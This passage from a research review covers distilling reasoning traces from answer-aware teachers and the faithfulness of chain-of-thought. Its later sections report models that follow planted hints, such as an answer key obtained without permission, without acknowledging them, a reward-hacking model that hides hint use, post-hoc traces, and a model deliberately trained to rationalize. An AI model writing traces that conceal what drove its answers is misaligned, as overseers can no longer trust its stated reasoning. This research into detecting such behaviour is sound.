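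Wang then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 coding examples with answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. With Fable 5's own reasoning, the student passed 64.6% of HumanEval+ and 52.4% of MBPP+. With the generated reasoning, it passed 68.3% and 59.5%, or about 6 more problems on HumanEval+ and 27 more on MBPP+.

Each result comes from one training run, and the runs were unstable. The model trained on Fable 5's reasoning scored 66.5% on HumanEval+ after 600 updates, 33.5% after 1,200 and 64.6% at the end. Training on the generated traces gave higher MBPP+ scores at all five checkpoints, but by as little as 2.1 points. The Fable 5 reasoning in this dataset may also have been only a summary, which would have been easier to beat than the full trace.

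How the new trace is written strongly affects the results. With the same answers from GPT-6.1-SOL, an OpenAI model, Wang's traces gave scores of 59.2% and 60.1%, while traces from another synthesis method gave 3.7% and 6.6%. The other method's traces used a generic voice and often restated the answer instead of deriving it. In other work, traces reconstructed from a model's answers have also improved student models.

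### Starting from the student's own drafts

Li and colleagues use a stronger model as an editor in *Beyond the Answer*. Their method, ReDiST, builds traces for questions that come with supporting documents:

1. The student writes four drafts for a question. A frozen copy of the student, the reader, helps to choose one, with preference for drafts that reached the right answer.
2. If the chosen draft is right, Qwen3-14B revises it using the documents, without being told the answer. If the draft is wrong, Qwen3-14B also receives the correct answer and repairs the reasoning.
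3. The reader receives the question, the documents and each version of the trace. A version passes if the reader then gives the correct answer.
4. The version that makes the correct answer most probable becomes the training trace. If none passes, a correct draft stays as it was, and a wrong one leaves the student with only the answer to learn.

On 4,000 MuSiQue questions, this produced 1,813 revised drafts, 253 unchanged drafts and 1,004 repairs. Another 621 questions kept only their answers. Each repair appears four times in the training mixture, so repairs make up about 60% of it. Revisions changed about 1% of the tokens, and repairs changed about 30%.

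The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on MuSiQue and on two other multi-hop datasets that it didn't train on.

| Training traces | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |
| Selected drafts, never edited | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| Wrong drafts left unrepaired | 57.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| Traces written without the student's draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |

On 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B produced better training traces by editing than by writing from scratch. ReDiST, which uses it as an editor, scored 68.6%. When Qwen3-14B wrote traces without seeing the answers and the researchers selected those best suited to the student, the best of three selection methods scored 63.0%. The difference is larger than the uncertainty from testing on 1,000 questions, which is about 3 points either way. On MuSiQue, the leading methods' scores are too close to rank.

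Repairing wrong drafts with the answer in view added 6.0 points on 2Wiki and 5.7 on HotpotQA. But the version without repairs was trained on the wrong drafts, each followed by the correct answer, so some of the gain may come from removing traces that contradict their answers. A version that dropped those drafts would be a fairer comparison.

None of these three studies measured whether the traces were factually true. The RLT's reward depends on the probabilities the student assigns, so a false step lowers the reward little if the student would make the same mistake. A student that misreads the pen offer in the same way would assign the free-pens explanation a high probability, which would earn it a good reward. Wang's critic scores how closely a trace resembles genuine ones. Li and colleagues instruct their editor to remove unsupported claims, but they acknowledge that a correct answer from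 the reader doesn't establish that each step is correct.

### Full solutions and room to improve

These successes need explaining, because showing the writer an answer and asking it to reach that answer lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. One difference is that the RLT receives a full solution, which leaves it less to invent than a bare answer does.

However, giving the writer a full solution isn't enough. Lee and colleagues' programming students did worse even though the writer had seen a complete reference program. But a program differs from a worked derivation because it shows the finished design without the reasoning behind it.

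*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested written derivations on 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 32 attempts. Training the model on its own explanations of the bare answers made it worse on new problems, as did training it directly on human solutions, which skip steps that a reader can fill in.

They then gave a frozen copy of the model each human solution and had it write out the missing steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on these fuller traces gave high scores on the training problems but worse results on new ones. Mendes and colleagues found places where the copy had forced a derivation towards a result it could see. To discourage such shortcuts, they added a second frozen copy that sees only a list of the solution's key results, and trained the student to move towards the copy with the full solution and away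 from the copy with the list:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[ \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{full}}\right) - \gamma\, \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{results}}\right) \right]$$

The loss discourages tokens that are likely given the results alone but not given the full solution. A student trained with this loss outperformed the untrained model on three sets of competition problems, especially when it had up to 128 attempts per problem. The full solutions helped only when training also penalized shortcuts.

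Another possible explanation is that weaker students have more to gain. The RLT's 7B student started at 10.0% on AIME 2024, whereas Qwen3-8B had little room to improve on MATH-500. This helps explain why a student improves, but not why RLT traces matched R1 traces, because the students trained on them started from the same model. Lee and colleagues also found that a student with room to improve gained less from answer-conditioned traces than from answer-blind ones.

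*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) tests weaker students, three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters trained on traces from a teacher, DeepSeek V4, for MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. Having the teacher explain a given answer for every question produced worse students than letting it reason without the answer. Showing the teacher the answer only when it had failed, and asking it to correct its reasoning, raised the students' average from 51.6% to 52.5% with one limit on their reasoning length, but lowered it from 52.8% to 52.7% with a shorter limit. The students had room to improve, since another training method brought them to 57.2%.

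Goncharov and colleagues also found the loss on multiple-choice questions, where Lee and colleagues had measured no penalty. This is further reason to doubt that the harm is limited to tasks without answer options.

### Fewer leaps or a more familiar style?

The remaining explanations are that the successful traces contain fewer leaps the student can't follow, and that their style is familiar to the student. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of style in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, using about 34,000 maths problems that the student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could solve. They compared the student's own correct traces with versions GPT-5.2 had repaired and with traces GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch. A reward model, which scores the quality of a solution, rated the student's own traces lowest.

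| Training traces | Reward-model score | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 1.47 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Under both training methods, the student learned more from its own traces than from the repaired versions, as measured by average accuracy on five maths tests. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's repairs had made the mathematical notation denser and removed connecting words. The repaired traces became useful again when a larger Qwen model made the repairs and preserved the student's style, although this changed the repairer as well as the style.

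Training on GPT-5.2's own traces worked slightly better than training on the student's traces under ordinary fine-tuning, but much worse under dynamic fine-tuning. Dynamic fine-tuning gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so it may favour text that resembles the student's own output.

A style already familiar to the student may have contributed to all three successes. The RLT and its students are all Qwen2.5 models, Wang's generator imitates the student's model family, and ReDiST edits the student's own drafts. When Qwen3-14B wrote the traces without those drafts, the student's 2Wiki score after training was below the 51.6% it had before.

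But style can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues' Qwen3-8B wrote its own answer-conditioned traces and still got much worse after training on them. In Wang's experiments, the student trained on reasoning and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in its family, scored only 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+, although the different answers may account for part of that. And in *Beyond the Answer*, the editor that changed the drafts most, Gemma4-E4B, produced a better student on 2Wiki (67.0%) than the larger Gemma4-26B-A4B (62.4%), which changed them less.

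The evidence for leaps is stronger. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, deleting the line that first stated the answer undid most of the harm, and such a small cut hardly changes a trace's style. The RLT's divergence term penalizes the same kind of unexplained early answer. Wang's critic may do so indirectly, because the genuine traces in its training data came from a model that had not been shown the answer and would rarely contain such a statement. Plan-guided writing is also meant to keep results out of the trace until the reasoning derives them.

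The RLT experiments can't separate unexplained leaps in reasoning from unfamiliar phrasing, because both raise the divergence. For example, R1 traces with low rewards tended to mention calculators or make brief jokes, which are not errors of logic. The experiment without the divergence term is an extreme case, since that teacher had been trained to make the solution probable by any means, and ordinary answer-conditioned traces rarely copy the whole solution. A more direct test would be to train an RLT on the 935 problems that Lee and colleagues used and compare its explanations with the student's own answer-blind traces.

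## What changes when the student writes the trace and a teacher that sees the answer corrects it?

In most of the methods described so far, a student copies text from a stronger or better-informed writer. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the student writes the training text itself ("on-policy"), and the teacher is a copy of the same model ("self-distillation"). The teacher is privileged because it sees a worked solution that the student doesn't. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method for maths problems with known solutions.

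### One training step

1. The student reads only the problem and writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It doesn't write anything. It reads the student's text and gives, at every position, its probabilities for the next token.
3. The student gives its own probabilities at the same positions, from the problem alone.
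4. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. At position *n*, with *p*<sub>T</sub> for the teacher and *p*<sub>S</sub> for the student, it is

$$D_n = \sum_v p_T(v)\, \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and the loss is the average of *D*<sub>*n*</sub> over the student's text. This is the forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. The reverse KL swaps the teacher and the student. After 50 updates, Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9% with the forward KL and to 37.5% with the reverse KL.

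Suppose the student has just finished a step, and only two words can come next:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Term in the sum | Student minus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) = −0.139 | +0.3 |
| so | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.365 | −0.3 |

The divergence is 0.226. The last column sets the direction of the update, as Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method. The update lowers the model's raw score for "wait" and raises its score for "so". A step of size 1 on those scores would lower the probability of "wait" from 0.40 to 0.27. Real updates are much smaller, and because they change the model's parameters, they also affect other positions.

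The method also caps how much any one token can add to the sum, a step this example leaves out. Zhao and colleagues added the cap because style words, such as "wait" and "so", dominated the training signal. With Qwen3-8B, the mean divergence was 0.79 at style words and 0.06 at mathematical ones.

### What this removes and what it keeps

An OPSD student trains on text it wrote from the question alone, so it can't learn unsupported early answers from its training text, as Lee and colleagues' students did. The teacher also corrects the student's failed attempts, which a correctness filter would discard.

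But the targets still depend on a solution the student won't have. Suppose a student working on the twelve pens writes "Four of the 12 pens are free, so the price is £". The teacher has read that the answer is £8 and may give 8 a probability close to 1. Training then makes the right answer more likely after a false statement. The teacher could have discouraged the false statement as the student began it, but only if it gave a lower probability to words that conflicted with the solution.

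OPSD measures much the same gap as the reward for Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, but closes it by changing the student instead of the teacher's text.

### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 100 updates. The table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another school competition, with 12 responses per problem.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | Best GRPO | OPSD after 100 updates | Best OPSD |
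|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The smallest model clearly improved, but the 4B model gained only 0.2 points after 100 updates. The "best" columns are inflated because they take the highest score that each model reached on each test during training. OPSD also needed less generated text, with one response of 1,024 tokens per problem where GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that training for longer can make performance collapse.

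Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write long, self-checking reasoning before they respond. In these experiments, the student wrote with the mode off, but the teacher scored the text with it on, and the tests were also run with it on. This difference became important later.

### Fewer words of doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, traced large drops in maths performance to missing expressions of uncertainty. They first measured how seeing a solution changes a model's writing, using 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B sometimes solved and counting ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

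| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Words of doubt | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Much of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the text being shorter, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two-thirds. Fine-tuning on the short, confident responses did severe damage, much as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

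The same thing happened when the student wrote its own text. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, a method closely related to OPSD in which the teacher sees a correct response the model produced earlier. When the teacher's prompt included the full trace, the student's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21.36 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.36 after GRPO and 9.18 after SDPO. The student's average next-token entropy also fell, from 0.378 to 0.248, so training changed more than its wording.

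The worked example with "wait" is realistic because the divergence between teacher and student was 1.9 to 3.8 times the average at forms of "wait", and 4.4 to 6.8 times the average at forms of "hmm".

One AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, sum to 999 and the columns sum to 99. The GRPO student checked its work repeatedly and found the correct answer, 45. The SDPO student correctly derived that the top row's digits must sum to 8 and each column's digits must sum to 9. It then counted ten options for each column without applying the top-row condition, and concluded that all 1,000 arrangements were valid.

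To test whether the missing words caused the loss, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Responses got shorter and scores fell, though less than with SDPO. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by much of the same team, describes a similar test with fine-tuning. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on 800 of its own correct traces, written without expressions of uncertainty, lowered its AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 30.0%. A 32-billion-parameter version fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Neither experiment separates the effect of losing the words from the effect of losing the checking that usually follows them, such as the sentence after "wait" where the model might have found its mistake.

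Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped only a little. Responses written from a solution then contained 31.4 words of doubt instead of 8.8, but SDPO still lowered the student's scores substantially.

In chemistry, however, SDPO had both shortened responses and improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry training and test questions share the same six types, whereas the maths training set has about 14,000 distinct problems and the tests contain new ones. When the researchers trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO quickly raised the score on those problems. Results on new problems were worse with smaller training sets.

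### How much of the gain needs the solution?

Kim and colleagues also tried the original OPSD setup on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose at first and then declined. When the student and teacher both used thinking mode, accuracy declined from the start. The early gains might therefore have come from the difference in mode between student and teacher rather than from the teacher seeing the solution.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested the effect of the solution by removing it from the teacher's prompt. They used three sizes of Qwen3, five competition tests and three training runs per setting. OPSD brought no lasting gain when the teacher, student and tests all used the same mode (thinking or non-thinking). The largest gains, at 4B and 8B, came when the teacher used thinking mode and the student wrote its traces and took the tests without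 it. In this set-up, after 100 updates, students whose teacher lacked the solution scored 15.2 points higher at 4B and 8.6 points higher at 8B than students whose teacher had it. The students were probably learning to reason without thinking mode as they already could with it.

With thinking mode on during the tests, as in the original paper, the difference between the two teachers was small and mixed. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. The average score of three Qwen3 models rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher saw the solution and to 55.4% when it didn't, so 1.9 points of the 2.7-point gain didn't depend on the solution.

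The solution did make the teacher itself much better at maths. When Qiu and Agarwal let it write, it solved 41–64% of problems that it had almost never solved unaided. It also recovered from a student's mistake in 75–89% of attempts, up from 49–66%. But seeing the solution didn't reliably help it tell correct passages from faulty ones. When asked whether a passage was correct so far, it flagged only 13–26% of those that contained an error.

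This matters in the pen example because a teacher can get from the student's false statement that four pens are free to £8 without treating the statement as wrong. OPSD uses the teacher's probabilities, not its stated verdicts, so Qiu and Agarwal also checked whether the divergence was larger on incorrect traces than on correct ones. In most settings, the divergence distinguished them little better than chance.

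They also found that a larger change in the teacher's targets did not predict a larger gain. Adding the solution raised the divergence by 0.058 to 0.076 on text written in thinking mode and by 0.031 to 0.042 on text written in non-thinking mode, yet the largest gains came from training on the non-thinking text. The comparison is imperfect because students had much more room to improve in non-thinking mode.

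The solution can still be useful. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts the part of the signal that comes only from the solution and keeps the target close to the original model. After 100 updates with thinking mode on throughout, it had raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while ordinary OPSD had lowered them by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Without the solution, the teacher in this set-up would have been identical to the student, and the student would have had nothing to learn from it, so the gain must have come from the solution.

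### Answer, solution or unrelated solution

Li and colleagues kept the student and teacher in the same mode and varied what the teacher saw. One teacher saw the full solution, another only the final answer, and another a different problem with its solution. The table gives the average accuracy of five models after training on responses of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens. Their average before training was 49.6%.

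| What the teacher saw | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| Unrelated problem and solution | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| Answer only | 45.9 | 44.6 |

With the longer responses, an unrelated solution did as well as the right one, and the answer alone did worst. When the researchers gave the teacher wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 40.8% or 42.2%, depending on how they chose the wrong answers. With correct answers to the same problems, it rose to 39.9%. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse by similar amounts with right and wrong answers. These results make it doubtful that the answer alone did worst because it left the teacher too much to invent. Perhaps the value of the answer had little effect because a trace often needs far more than 1,024 tokens to reach its result. Most of these figures come from a single training seed, so small differences mean little.

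The size of the divergence again predicted results poorly. Showing the teacher only the answer changed its probabilities least and gave the worst results. But adding a full reasoning trace to the solution raised Qwen3-1.7B's initial divergence from 0.141 to 0.218 and lowered its final score from 35.3% to 30.8%.

These experiments also complicate the account of lost doubt. When student and teacher were both in thinking mode, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average, but responses grew 18% longer. Kim and colleagues' students wrote less, perhaps because they were trained on whole responses of up to 20,480 tokens, while Li and colleagues trained only on the opening. The teacher's mode also affected how often the student wrote "wait". Before training, 31.6% of Qwen3-4B's responses without thinking mode contained the word. After training, the share rose to 47.0% with a teacher in thinking mode and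 fell to 18.2% with a teacher that had the mode off. Both teachers had the solution, so a teacher that sees it doesn't always make the student use the word less.

### Showing the structure instead

If a full solution ties the teacher to details that the student can't foresee, a more abstract description might work better. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a larger Qwen model turn each solution into an outline. The outline lists the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and the steps in order, with each step's operation, conditions for use and result. The teacher sees the outline instead of the solution, and the rest of OPSD stays the same.

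| Model | Before training | OPSD with the full solution | OPSD with the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.8 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 63.6 | 65.4 |

These are averages over the same three competition tests as in the original paper. The outline leads at every size, but the researchers picked the best training checkpoint separately for each test. When they used the single best checkpoint of each model for all three tests, the outline's lead was −0.7, 0.0 and 0.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Most of the advantage may come from picking checkpoints separately.

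The outline's content seemed to matter. At 4B, intact outlines gave 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for outlines with their steps in an incoherent order and 61.8% for outlines taken from other problems. But outlines from other problems still did as well as the full solution to the problem at hand, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' result with unrelated solutions.

### What this could mean for hallucination

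In the outline study, OPSD students sometimes hallucinated a reference solution, answer key or hint, referring to it although their prompt contained only the question. This happened in 2.2% of responses to held-out problems after ordinary OPSD and in 0.4% after OPSD with outlines.

Losing expressions of uncertainty could cause other hallucinations. On a factual question, a student might state a guessed name as fact instead of writing "maybe" before it, or skip the check that would have corrected it. Kim and colleagues warn that such training may produce wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. None of these studies has tested this by counting false statements in answers to ordinary factual questions before and after OPSD.

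The nearest measurement is of stated confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each response with a number for how sure they were. They argue that a teacher with the answer is almost certain, and that the student learns this certainty without the evidence behind it. They tested two models on science questions and software tool use, before and after two kinds of self-distillation with a privileged teacher. In all eight comparisons, stated confidence rose but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed. On the science questions, one method raised Qwen3-8B's confidence from 90% to 97% and its accuracy from 31% to 49%, which left it still badly overconfident. Many of the chemistry questions in the science set ask for calculations or predictions about molecules, so they are a limited test of factual recall.

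Zhang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by replacing the confidence figure in the training text with the share of the student's own attempts that were correct. With the other method, SDPO, this change moved Qwen3-8B's confidence on the science questions from 12.9 points too high to 3.3 points too low.

The teacher's instructions can also train a student to abstain when a question can't be answered. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) told the teacher to answer if the question allowed it and otherwise to abstain, but didn't show it an answer. They trained the student on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate missing. After ten updates, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions in maths, history and science, up from 47.0%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Training on the same problem with the rate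 restored did not improve abstention.

Before this training, Qwen3-4B often wrote in its reasoning that information was missing. In more than 40% of those cases, it then made up an assumption and answered anyway. The training made this almost ten times rarer and cut the length of the model's reasoning on unanswerable questions by about half.

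## Do these traces show how a model actually reaches its answers?

Researchers have judged the training methods described so far mainly by students' accuracy, and occasionally by whether the traces were true. Faithfulness is a separate matter, and it applies both to the model that wrote the training traces and to the student that learned from them.

A trace written from a known answer can't show how the model that wrote it found the answer, because the answer was in the prompt. At most, the steps may match those the model would have taken without the answer, on a problem it could already solve.

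A trace written without seeing the answer might faithfully describe how the model that wrote it solved the problem. When a student model copies that trace, it describes at best how the teacher solved the problem. DeepSeek-R1 is hundreds of times larger than its smallest student, so the two models may produce the same sentence in quite different ways.

After training, the student writes its own traces. Finding out whether it uses them to reach its answers requires experiments on the student, because knowing what kind of trace it learned from isn't enough to tell.

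### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

One kind of experiment introduces something that could influence a model's answer and checks whether the trace mentions it. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. A trace that justifies the new choice without mentioning the hint has left out a cause of the answer.

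According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They biased models towards particular answers, for example with a suggestion from a supposed expert, and the models gave explanations that didn't mention the bias. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two reasoning models six kinds of hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

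Those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open models, several released around the start of 2026, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
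| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

(The hints in the table are shortened.) The overall rate was 69.7%, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

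These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the 2025 study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. With a second classifier, which accepted any trace containing hint-related words such as "professor", the overall rate was 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3%. Many traces evidently mentioned the professor but then argued as if the professor's opinion had not influenced the answer.

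The low rate for the earlier-conversation hint may also be misleading. Young compared one answer without the hint to one answer with it, and models sometimes change their answers by chance. A sixth hint, which only moved the target option to first place, changed 186 of 5,976 answers. If chance alone causes about that many switches, it could account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, and in those cases the hint would have had no influence to report.

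A trace that omits a hint the model used is incomplete. Even if a trace mentions the hint, the rest of it may still be unfaithful, and the test covers only influences that the researchers thought to plant.

The hint with the answer key closely resembles an answer-conditioned prompt. A faithful trace would acknowledge the supplied answer, but RAVR's prompt and the suppression prompts of Peng and colleagues forbid this, so the resulting traces fail the hint test by design. This doesn't imply that student models learn to conceal hints, because their training prompts usually don't contain the answer.

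Young also counted hint-related words in the traces and in the final responses. On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained them, but only 28.6% of the responses did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Methods such as *TraceForge* reconstruct hidden reasoning from a model's final response, so they will probably miss influences that the original trace disclosed.

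### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its trace at all. They had the model write a trace, cut it off after each sentence, and asked for the answer at each point. If the model's answer after the first sentence is the same as the answer it gives after the full trace, the remaining sentences didn't change it.

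*LIFT* (2025) expresses the same test with probabilities. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and a trace with steps *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>*n*</sub>, the score for step *i* is how much the answer's log-probability drops when that step and everything after it disappear:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

In the example of twelve pens at 3 for £2, a model might give £8 a probability of 0.98 after the full grouping trace. The researchers cut the trace after "so there are four groups of three pens", which removes the multiplication. If the probability falls to 0.25, the score is log 0.98 − log 0.25 = 1.37, and the multiplication mattered. If it falls only to 0.90, the score is 0.09, and the multiplication made little difference.

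In a second test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue from there. In the pen example, the trace might contain "4 × 2 = 10", and a model that relies on its trace should then answer £10.

Their main model had 175 billion parameters. For each test, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the trace came before the cut or the mistake, and took the area above the curve as the score. It is 0 if the answer never changes, and higher scores mean that the answer depends more on the trace. These are the results for five of their eight tasks:

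| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, answers depended on the trace more than on most tasks, but the trace barely improved accuracy. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers more often than the largest model on seven of the eight tasks, probably because the largest model could answer more questions without a trace.

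Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with strings of dots, and accuracy was no higher than with no trace. Rewording the traces barely affected accuracy. So the models weren't just benefiting from extra tokens or from a code hidden in the wording.

### What these tests can and can't show

A low score on the cutting test has more than one explanation. A model might divide 12 by 3 internally, settle on £8, and then write out the same division. Its trace would be post-hoc but still describe the process correctly, which is why Lanham and colleagues say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. Or the model might use the written sum when it is there but be able to answer without it, just as someone who can add two numbers mentally may still read the total off a piece of paper.

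The mistake test has a similar weakness. A model that notices "4 × 2 = 10" and silently corrects it gives the same answer as a model that ignores the trace. Modern reasoning models often check their work, so the problem matters more now than it did in 2023.

A high score can also mislead. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that sensitivity to corruption depends largely on where the trace states its answer. When the stated answer conflicted with the model's own correct computation, the model tended to give the stated answer. Corrupting the last line of a trace can therefore change the result because that line contains the answer, whether or not the model used the earlier steps.

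Developers also can't safely train models to improve these scores. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models rewarded for changing their answers when part of the trace was removed wrote shorter, less informative traces that often failed to derive the answer. The models therefore had to guess more, and guesses change easily. Models rewarded for being sensitive to inserted mistakes explored less and corrected themselves less.

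### Newer evidence on when models settle on an answer

Theory gives one reason to expect some traces to affect the answer, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its next token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that when every step of a task needs the previous step's result, a model's accuracy depends on what its trace contains. Replacing the trace with text that doesn't depend on it lowers accuracy to what the model could achieve without written reasoning, however it was trained. On such a task, a student model can't just guess the answer and then write a trace to justify it.

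But models can solve a growing range of problems without writing out their working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier models in the same tests, the limit was about 6 minutes.

A model's answer may be set before it writes its trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the trace began.

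Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked when nine open models settled on an answer to problems from seven reasoning datasets. At each step, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token and counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3. They then checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. The model's commitment and the trace matched at only 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4% to 92% and depended much more on the problems than on the model.

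In 58% of the mismatches, the model kept writing while its internal signal barely changed. Li and colleagues call these steps "confabulated". This result partly follows from the definition, which selects steps where the signal barely changes. Better evidence is that accuracy changed by only 0.2 points when they replaced the text of such steps. The signal is also an approximation, and a model could use a step in ways the signal doesn't capture.

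The study includes three students that DeepSeek trained on R1's answer-blind traces, and ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. Average agreement was almost the same at 7 billion parameters (71.9% for the R1 student against 72.4% for the ordinary model), higher for the student at 14 billion (55.7% against 50.1%), and lower for the student at 32 billion (55.7% against 66.3%). Copying a strong model's full reasoning didn't reliably make the students' traces a better guide to when they had settled on an answer.

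### A model made to rationalize on purpose

A test of faithfulness is hard to validate when nobody knows which traces are faithful. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) therefore created a model whose reasoning was post-hoc by design.

The researchers used three tasks: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. Qwen3-4B solved fewer than 20% of these problems without written reasoning and more than 90% with it, so the trace normally matters. For each task, they fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 verified traces to create a healthy baseline.

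The post-hoc version kept the same traces but added the correct answer and a request for plausible reasoning to every prompt. The two models therefore learned to write identical text from different prompts.

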